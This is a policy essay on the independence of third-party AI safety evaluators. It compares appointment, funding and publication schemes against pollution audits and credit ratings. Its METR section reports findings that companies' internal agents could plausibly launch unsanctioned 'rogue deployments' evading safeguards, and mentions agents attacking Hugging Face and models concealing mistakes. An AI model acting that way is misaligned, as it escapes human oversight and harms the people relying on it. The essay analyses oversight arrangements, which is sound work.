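Sceptics can reasonably reply that a weak voluntary scheme may make a strong compulsory one less likely. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports experts and former government evaluators as saying that the companies seem to want to set the terms of their own safety protocols. President Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he will let them continue. But Anthropic says it has called for regulation for years, and both it and OpenAI backed two California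 bills on independent verification that the governor signed in September. So it is far from clear that the voluntary schemes have displaced any law.

Evaluators also differ in how much they depend on developers. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. This funding largely resolves Venkatasubramanian's question about who pays, at least for METR. It does much less to address Chowdhury's point, because donors can't give METR access to an unreleased model.

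### What would count as evidence

Sceptics would expect developers to drop evaluators who embarrass them and to narrow the scope of evaluations to exclude known weaknesses, while their opponents would expect developers to invite critical evaluators back with at least as much access as before.

The record so far is short and mixed. METR helped to write an unflattering account of the Hugging Face attack in August, and in November OpenAI gave it two more assessments, one of them with an open brief. This seems to conflict with the simplest version of the substitution argument. Redwood, which worked on the same investigation, is not among the four November assessors, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI passed it over or Redwood didn't want the job. According to NPR, Sydney Von Arx, the Nightingale founder, objects that only two of the four teams seem able to talk to employees and that none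 can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Evaluators have proposed some more exact tests. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked developers to use evaluators that have no other significant business with them. Accenture does not meet that condition, because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The signatories also asked developers to embed several organisations and encourage them to share where their conclusions differ. Published disagreement would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view, since a leader gains little by hiring a mild evaluator if a stricter one is also embedded and free to contradict it.

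The false-assurance argument would be easier to test, and the test wouldn't require a developer's permission. A researcher could show METR's summary of Opus 5.5 to people who buy AI systems for a living, then ask them a day later what METR had checked.

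## The view that independence must be set by rules, not by the developer

The substitutes that sceptics list depend on choices the developer makes. A leader can pick a milder evaluator or drop a strict one because he decides whom to appoint and whether to renew the contract. Supporters of a third view agree, and conclude that someone else should make these choices. They think outside evaluation works only if rules determine who appoints the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator sees and who publishes the result.

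### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, six days after Altman's pledge. The signatories wanted several evaluators at each developer, none with other significant business there. They asked for full editorial control and a ban on any payment that depends on the findings. They also wanted the access a senior employee would have for the same kind of risk assessment, including candid one-to-one talks with staff, and a direct line to the company's board. Developers would have a time limit for requesting redactions, and could request them only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators would be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding would continue after an unflattering report.

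More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by October, according to Reuters. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Chowdhury, Kokotajlo and Freedman also signed, so the letter has support from people who disagree about which dangers of AI matter most.

The signatories want such conditions "standardized, codified, and enforced", but they do not ask for someone other than the developer to appoint the evaluators. A developer could meet every condition in the letter and still choose the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. The protection from retaliation is also hard to apply to the most common form, not inviting an evaluator back, because the company can always say that it needed different expertise.

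### Two plans for new institutions

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes audits of whole companies as well as single models. Miles Brundage, the lead author, who found it hard to publish at OpenAI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The paper describes four levels of assurance, ranging from one where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to one where they could rule out significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. So for now, even an auditor the developer did not choose would have trouble catching a developer determined to deceive.

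Brundage and colleagues want to protect independence by having auditors disclose their financial ties and by setting standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. A new body would check the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They are less definite about payment, saying only that alternatives to having the audited company pay deserve urgent study. Several co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably gain business if audits became normal. This is a reason to read their case for more auditing with some care, though the limits on auditors would also bind their employers.

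*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a payment system in response to the problem Chowdhury had described to Reuters. The law would require companies to pay for evaluation, but they would have no say in who carries it out. An oversight body would license the evaluators, a separately governed fund would assign and pay them, and an arbitration authority would settle disputes over access. Most of these bodies do not exist yet.

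Kalkar and colleagues draw on precedents that support some parts of this plan better than others. Compulsory fees fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. This is a good precedent for a levy, but the companies still choose their own auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer to what Kalkar and colleagues want. It can order an outside review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself and charge the firm for the review.

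### From the levy to the published result

The money could come from the scheme that Koivula and Tlaie proposed in 2025. Leading developers would pay perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. A hypothetical developer that invests $40 billion a year would owe $20 million, more than METR received in contributions in 2024. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that leading companies would each pay $10 million to $50 million, about as much as large listed companies pay for a financial audit.

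Contributions to their fund would be voluntary, and they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start it. A developer that disliked the findings could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta funds the board through a trust and cannot take the money back, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have legislators replace voluntary contributions with a compulsory levy, paid in advance.

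Next, the fund has to choose an evaluator. Under the November plan, candidates set out in writing the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they will need. A committee rejects inadequate proposals before comparing prices. The developer can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks the skills, but it can't propose one itself. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period so that none comes to depend on one company. Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat have tried something similar in an experiment with pollution audits.

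Suppose the winning proposal is to find out whether the developer's new model conceals its mistakes, and the evaluator needs the logs of how staff have used it. The developer can't reject the question. It can object to handing over the logs, but must then offer an alternative, and if the two sides can't agree, the arbitration authority decides. To keep the developer's secrets from rivals, the oversight body would vet the evaluators, restrict the copying of sensitive material and withdraw the licence of anyone who mishandled it.

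Once the evaluator has written its findings, the developer can dispute them or fix the fault, and the evaluator then tests the model again. Any unresolved dispute stays on the record. The fund pays the evaluator for each agreed stage of work it completes, however well the model does. The fund never sees the findings, so the people who assign its work can't punish an evaluator for them, although they do consider the oversight body's reviews of the evaluator's work.

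The plan is most cautious about publication. The developer and the oversight body receive the full report, and a regulator or court receives it if the developer has to correct something. The public gets a formal statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. Some evaluators already publish their full reports on their websites, according to NPR, so a law that followed this plan too literally could leave the public with less information than it sometimes gets now. The open letter's signatories ask for findings and evidence to be released. Legislators could make the public statement a minimum and let evaluators publish more, but that would bring back the arguments about what counts as a trade secret.

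### "Insufficient evidence" as a result

If the developer never supplies the logs, the evaluator will find no sign that the model conceals its mistakes, and a hurried reader will take that as good news. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to be allowed to report "insufficient evidence", so that a developer can't get a passing result by withholding evidence.

This rule would also affect developers with nothing to hide. Suppose evaluators ask ten developers for their logs, and two of the ten sets contain something damaging. If missing logs don't affect the result, those two developers will withhold theirs and all ten will pass. If missing logs lead to a finding of "insufficient evidence", the other eight have a strong reason to hand theirs over, and the two that still refuse will stand out. Notices of redaction tell readers little when innocent developers also redact a great deal,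 but under this rule an innocent developer could avoid suspicion by supplying the logs under secure conditions.

The scheme is less effective where evaluators lack good methods, as in Cotra's example of whether an AI system would try to escape human control. An honest evaluator might have to answer "insufficient evidence" on that question for years. A developer that withheld its logs could then go unnoticed, because other developers would get the same result simply for lack of a good method. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to identify what they couldn't assess because information was missing, and to disclose when no reliable method exists. Readers can draw the right conclusion only if evaluators clearly separate these two explanations.

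Evaluators with a legal right to evidence do not always get it, either. Kalkar and colleagues cite the case of Michigan's auditor general, who asked the state's unemployment agency for data about an algorithm it used. The agency relied on an outside software company to handle such requests and failed to provide credible, complete and timely data, which delayed the audits.

Someone also has to attach a consequence to the finding. Under the November plan, evaluators supply evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide how to act on it. If a developer can still release a model marked "insufficient evidence" on the planned day and to the planned customers, it may prefer that result to a bad one.

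### What existing rules require

Legislators have enacted much less than this. The strongest law is SB 315 in Illinois, which the governor signed on 6 July. From 1 January 2028, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues add that the audits are annual and concern catastrophic risks. NPR's September report that no law made third-party evaluation compulsory is correct only for laws now in effect.

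California's governor signed two bills in September. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. No developer has to hire one. Under AB 1405, AI auditors must register with the state by 2029.

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research, but the code does not say what that means in practice.

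The White House accord is a single page of voluntary pledges. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by evaluators that the Department of Commerce had licensed. It had not become law as of October.

The table is based on summaries by Kalkar and colleagues, MINT Research and Reuters. A dash means the summaries mention no provision on that point, though the full legal text may contain one.

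| Measure | Who appoints | Who pays | What access | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer, which must choose a competent and financially independent auditor | Presumably the developer, which commissions the audit | — | The developer, in summary |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | The developer, if it wants an evaluation; the state designates or registers evaluators | — | — | — |
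| EU Code of Practice (binds companies that sign) | The developer | — | Adequate access, information and time | — |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer, by implication | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| FRONTIER AI Act (a bill as of October 2026) | The Department of Commerce licenses evaluators; who picks among them is unclear | — | — | — |

No current measure clearly takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Illinois requires developers to be audited but lets them hire the auditor and publish the summary. The auditor may hope to be rehired the next year, so its independence will depend heavily on how strictly Illinois interprets "financially independent".

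California has the opposite problem, since the state checks the evaluators but developers don't have to use them. Its scheme also shares the weakness that Scholl sees in government-certified credit rating agencies. A licence keeps out incompetent evaluators, but a developer can still look for the most lenient competent one. The FRONTIER AI Act would have the same weakness if developers could choose among licensed firms.

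Other American measures would change the incentives in less obvious ways. A pilot scheme in Connecticut offers companies that pass verification some help with their evidence in civil cases, the kind of reward that worries Scholl. A draft federal bill from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give evaluators immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would protect honest evaluators from retaliatory suits by developers, as the open letter demands, but it would also protect careless evaluators from suits by people harmed after relying on their work.

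### Too few evaluators

Freedman of Fathom estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations, according to NPR. Supporters of compulsory evaluation reply that the field is small because nobody has to use it. A piece in Fortune (2026) argues that METR, Apollo, SecureBio and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise, but that the field lacks a system that "requires and rewards independent evaluation".

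A rough calculation suggests that the shortage is serious but not hopeless. Apollo is putting six people into OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers, thezvi reports. An assessment of that size takes 24 person-months. If five developers each needed one every six months, the ten assessments a year would require 20 full-time people. Covering all four kinds of risk in *Frontier AI Auditing* (misuse, unintended behaviour, weak security and wider social harms) would take about 80. That is more people than METR employs, but a field with tens of millions of dollars in guaranteed fees could probably recruit them. If Krell is right that six people can't properly audit a leading developer, the total would be much larger.

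Assignment makes the shortage worse in one respect, because a fund needs several qualified candidates for each job. If only one organisation can do the work, the fund has no choice to make and the organisation has no competitor to keep it honest. Developers may shrink the pool further. Reuters reports that they have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to whole organisations, five developers would need five different organisations for every subject.

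Conflicts of interest rule out some of the best candidates. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. It also receives free computing from developers and admits that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. A levy could pay for the computing fairly easily. The personal relationships are harder to deal with, because a strict rule against them would disqualify a good part of the field.

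Kalkar and colleagues would spend some of the levy on training and on grants for new evaluators, and phase in duties as the methods improve. That is sensible, but it means the full scheme couldn't apply to the models developers are releasing now.

### Rules that the industry helps to write

Developers have an interest in these rules and the money to influence them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A finding that a model conceals its mistakes from users would fall well short of that threshold, so an evaluator could be fully independent and still have no effect on the developer.

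Evaluators have interests too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the AI Evaluator Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and people who move between the industry and the evaluators. He gives the example of Page Hedley, who once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and now runs Guidelight, one of the forum's members.

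Bak-Coleman's second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), is about AEF-1, the forum's voluntary standard. He claims that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the company under evaluation, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. In his invented example, a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary during the evaluation.

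If he is right about these gaps, they are a good argument against relying on AEF-1, but not against rules in general. The cooling-off periods in *Frontier AI Auditing* directly address the job offer. A fund that assigns evaluators removes most of the developer's power to reward them with future access, and a compulsory levy would make them less dependent on donors. So the stricter version of the third view meets many of Bak-Coleman's objections better than the open letter does.

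Rules on independence offer less protection against a shared outlook. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators and developers' staff belong to the same social circles and think alike about which risks matter. Such people could all overlook the same question even if none of them had a financial conflict of interest. Bringing in specialists from medicine or education and evaluators from outside those circles would help, but Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good way to manage ideological conflicts of interest.

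### Governments that keep findings to themselves

A public authority that takes these powers from developers could misuse them too. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had judged them secure. That cut off the UK AI Security Institute, which normally tests models before release. The UK government announced on 12 October that the US had reversed the policy, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

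In terms of the five stages, the American government had blocked the evidence, so there was no British finding to suppress. The institute's reliance on voluntary access could also affect what it publishes. Taxpayers pay its staff, but it may lose access to the next model, which gives it some of the same reasons to be tactful as METR.

Government testers also have sound reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of how a model helped to design a dangerous virus could help someone else do it. But without a settled rule, officials decide case by case what to withhold, and one who wants to spare a minister embarrassment can give the same security reasons as one who is worried about a virus.

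In the United States, the federal government reviews leading AI models under a voluntary framework that it has kept confidential. The framework resulted from an executive order of 2 June. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump, on behalf of a coalition of advocates, to publish it. The government tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As long as the framework stays confidential, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI would have to publish an unwelcome result from such a review, could choose to, or would have to keep it secret. The draft federal bill from June would also make CAISI the main body that licenses private evaluators, so its own openness would matter even more.

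Kalkar and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They suggest that insulating the oversight body from political shifts may be wise, and they want every evaluation to produce a public statement. If officials had to publish the overall result even when they kept the evidence secret, they could not hide a failure, though they could still hide its details.

Another safeguard is to have several governments test the same model, since one may publish what another would rather hide. But their tests are less separate than they look. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the three published joint exercises of the international network of government institutes and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is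 no record of it running a model. An institute that hasn't run the model can put its name to a joint report without being able to check the results.

Involving several governments also doesn't help much if one of them can shut out the others. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and in September a single instruction from Washington stopped the British tests. The June draft would also override some state AI laws, which could weaken another check on what the federal government withholds.

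## Whether evaluators who depend on a developer soften their findings

Plans to assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund are based on the assumption that an evaluator who depends on a developer will write a more favorable report. This is plausible but hard to test for AI, because there is rarely a second, trusted measurement to compare with the evaluator's. It is easier to test in factory audits, because if an auditor reports how much soot a boiler emits, someone else can measure it again the following week.

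*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat that is probably the best causal evidence on whether evaluators soften their findings when they depend on the firms they evaluate.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring yearly audits of plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and waste water, and sent their report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

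The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and each audit team could take at most 15 plants a year. Teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. Some people now propose similar rules for AI evaluators, including rotation.

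The rules did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator thought so little of the reports that its review was mostly a formality.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues changed the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. In this treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and the plants had to accept them. A central pool paid every auditor the same 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay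 to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59% of the same plants above it. The auditors had put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good. Across all the pollutants, they had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

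Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5 in every 100 readings. Some auditors still cheated. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, while the colleges found only 14% there.

Duflo and colleagues checked whether the reports had improved only because more honest firms joined the scheme. They could do this because some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it than when the plant had hired it, so the problem was not only that some firms were less honest than others.

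Plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished plants. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off the power, in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly at the plants most likely to face these penalties.

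#### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the treatment group got all the reforms together, so the trial shows only their combined effect. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they doubted that some would do much alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could still shop for a lenient one. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price could not have afforded to take the measurements. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing the work properly. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have had a reason to be lenient, because plants would go on rehiring the lenient ones.

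The evidence that the accuracy bonus made auditors more truthful is weaker. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

An AI evaluator that refuses developers' money adopts the independent payment used in the Gujarat trial, but not the random assignment or back-checks. The trial did not estimate the effect of independent payment without those other measures.

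There are also reasons to expect AI evaluators to cheat less than Gujarat's auditors did. The auditors worked in a market where audits were cheap and some auditors seem to have made up numbers. AI evaluators publish under their own names, and their readers include other experts. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors may guard their reputations more carefully when a market has only a few firms, but add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without oversight. The trial is good evidence that dependence can corrupt reports, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in AI.

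### Credit ratings and company accounts

An AI evaluator who softens a report is more likely to describe a worrying result as preliminary, or to decide that it doesn't belong in the summary, than to invent a measurement. Credit rating agencies make similar judgements when they estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating.

Strobl and Xia (2011), whose study Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Because both agencies rated the same companies, the gap can't have arisen merely because one had safer customers. However, the study was not a randomised trial, and the agencies' methods might differ more for some kinds of borrower than for others.

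Griffin and Tang (2011), also summarised by Duflo and colleagues, studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from pools of other people's debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than its ratings team, which was more involved with the business side. Downgrades tended to follow where the two teams differed in accuracy.

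An AI evaluator could separate the staff who negotiate access from the staff who write the findings, though that would be hard for an organisation as small as METR.

Evaluators can soften their findings without being dishonest. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman argue that accountants are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They call this process "moral seduction". An accountant who wants to keep a client can compromise her judgment without ever deciding to. One year she accepts a doubtful figure because the case for it seems reasonable. The next year a slightly worse figure seems reasonable too, and rejecting it would mean admitting that she was wrong before.

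That paper is theoretical, but Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had already described an experiment in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). They gave 139 professional auditors the same ambiguous accounting problems about a company, and asked some to imagine that it had hired them and others to imagine that a different company had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to accept its accounts. Even an imaginary client was enough to produce a difference, though the size of that difference may not carry over to real audits, where a mistake can end in a lawsuit.

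If this account is right, an evaluator's sincere belief that it was not swayed is weak evidence that it wasn't. The Gujarat results are more encouraging because most of the false readings disappeared when the arrangement changed, whatever mix of bias and calculation had produced them.

The usual illustration of these pressures is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. The case can't show that the money caused the failure, because nobody knows what Andersen would have signed without it. But those fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a large firm can fail in this way even when it could easily afford to lose the client, although the partners who handled Enron had much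 more to lose than the firm did.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had also asked for mandatory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

### Who pays for AI evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

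The count gives a quick quiz the same weight as a month's investigation, so it is a poor measure of how much outsiders contribute to what people know about a model. It also doesn't show whether evaluators who take developers' money write milder reports. It does show that about two-thirds of the published tests come from people who work for the developer, so the argument about outside evaluators' finances applies only to the remaining third.

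Evaluators who take nothing from developers have little to fear from any one of them but may worry about displeasing a donor. They also tend to share funders. Outside evaluators get their money from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and this funding is more concentrated than chance would produce. If several evaluators share a donor, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were funded separately.

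#### FrontierMath

A mapping like this can include only what organisations disclose, and they sometimes disclose late. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch acknowledged the funding that December, when OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25% on it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

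Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch later said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. For several weeks, people who cited FrontierMath as an independent test did not know that OpenAI had funded it, though the episode does not show that the funding changed a score.

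#### METR and Faculty

METR has gone further than most to avoid developers' money, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Its *Updates* page lists about $71 million in new commitments, which give it a good deal of freedom to turn down money that comes with conditions.

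METR's rules on donations used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses the concern about staff but does not clearly address the one about investors, since someone can own a stake in Anthropic without working there.

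METR still takes free computing power from developers. Barnes wrote that several developers also gave METR continuous free access to their models for research, even when it was not evaluating anything for them. She listed this access among the reasons METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR also competes with developers for staff, because it needs people who understand how the newest models are made.

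Faculty, by contrast, works inside Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for its work directly. Anthropic told reporters that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Accenture had agreed to buy Faculty for about $1 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal*.

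Accenture, Faculty's parent company, makes money by helping other companies use Anthropic's model Claude, and this may be a larger conflict of interest than the fee. Nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) announced the joint business group, which included a dedicated Claude practice at Accenture and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Faculty reported that Claude conceals its mistakes, some of Accenture's customers might cancel their projects, and Accenture would lose sales even if Anthropic took no offense at the finding.

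Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models, which is probably true. A large consulting firm can also supply far more people than a nonprofit. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's business, whereas a small evaluator that depended on one developer's fees might have to close. That doesn't guarantee candid reports, since Andersen could have survived without Enron. It matters more whether the people who write Faculty's reports, and the managers who decide their promotions, would suffer for a damaging report. Accenture could reduce that risk by keeping Faculty's evaluators out of the joint business group and judging their work separately.

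None of this shows that Faculty will soften its findings, but its arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat, where the audited company chose and paid the auditor. Accenture also has a stake in Claude's success. Under METR's arrangement, the developer doesn't pay METR but can still refuse it access.

### Whether refusing payment is enough

METR has described the effects of depending on developers for access. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It published the results that May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

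Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on all four.

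METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means to do this, whether they might have a motive to try, and whether the companies' safeguards would leave them an opportunity. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to stop. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

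The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor corrections and additions in response. This improved on some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as pilots without formal arrangements or commitments on access.

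#### The silent exit

METR also let each company withdraw from the exercise for any reason, at any time before the company approved the disclosure of its information, without the public learning that it had taken part. METR prepared its private reports before the companies gave that approval, so a company could read METR's findings and then withdraw.

Suppose six companies join an evaluation that lets them withdraw after reading their private reports. Two turn out to have very poor monitoring, and both withdraw. The public report then covers only the four companies with decent monitoring. Every sentence in it is true, but readers get too favourable a picture of the industry, and they can't correct for this because they don't know that anyone left.

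The company's option to withdraw can also influence an evaluator when the company doesn't use it. An evaluator who has spent a month on a company's models will not want to lose the work, and so has a reason to word the private report in a way that keeps the company from withdrawing. The option gives the company some of the power of an approval right, but at an earlier stage.

METR had a defensible reason to offer companies an easy way out. No such exercise had taken place before, and some of the four companies might otherwise have refused to join, in which case the public would have learned less. That argument is reasonable for a pilot, but it weakens each time companies take part without serious harm to themselves.

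#### The claims that METR left out

METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong working relationships with developers, and that this dependence affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions during it. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to a company's redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. In some cases it "refrained from making an unflattering claim" that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

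METR's summary doesn't settle whether the cuts described in that last admission biased the report. Any careful author cuts claims that are both shaky and beside the point, but METR mentions cutting only unflattering ones. If it cut equally weak flattering claims just as readily, these cuts did not bias the report. If it was more likely to keep the flattering ones, the report leans towards the companies, even though METR could defend each cut. Someone with no ties to developers could find out by reading the discarded claims of both kinds.

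METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions. It concedes that the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability".

METR's main finding, that four leading AI companies' own agents could plausibly run without permission, supports its judgement. An evaluator determined to please those companies would not have written that, or warned that the danger would soon grow. The warning was also well founded, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two months after publication.

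METR is judging its own impartiality, and Moore and colleagues' theory predicts that an evaluator in its position would feel impartial whether or not it was. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR disclosed the pressure it was under. Readers who know about that pressure can treat the report more cautiously, but they can't tell how much more cautious to be.

The lack of comparisons may be a bigger loss than the missing claims. If one of the four companies monitored its agents much less carefully than the others, that would be very useful for a regulator or a customer to know, and that company would have the most reason to keep it quiet. METR could have spared such a company embarrassment without falsifying anything, by reporting only on the industry as a whole.

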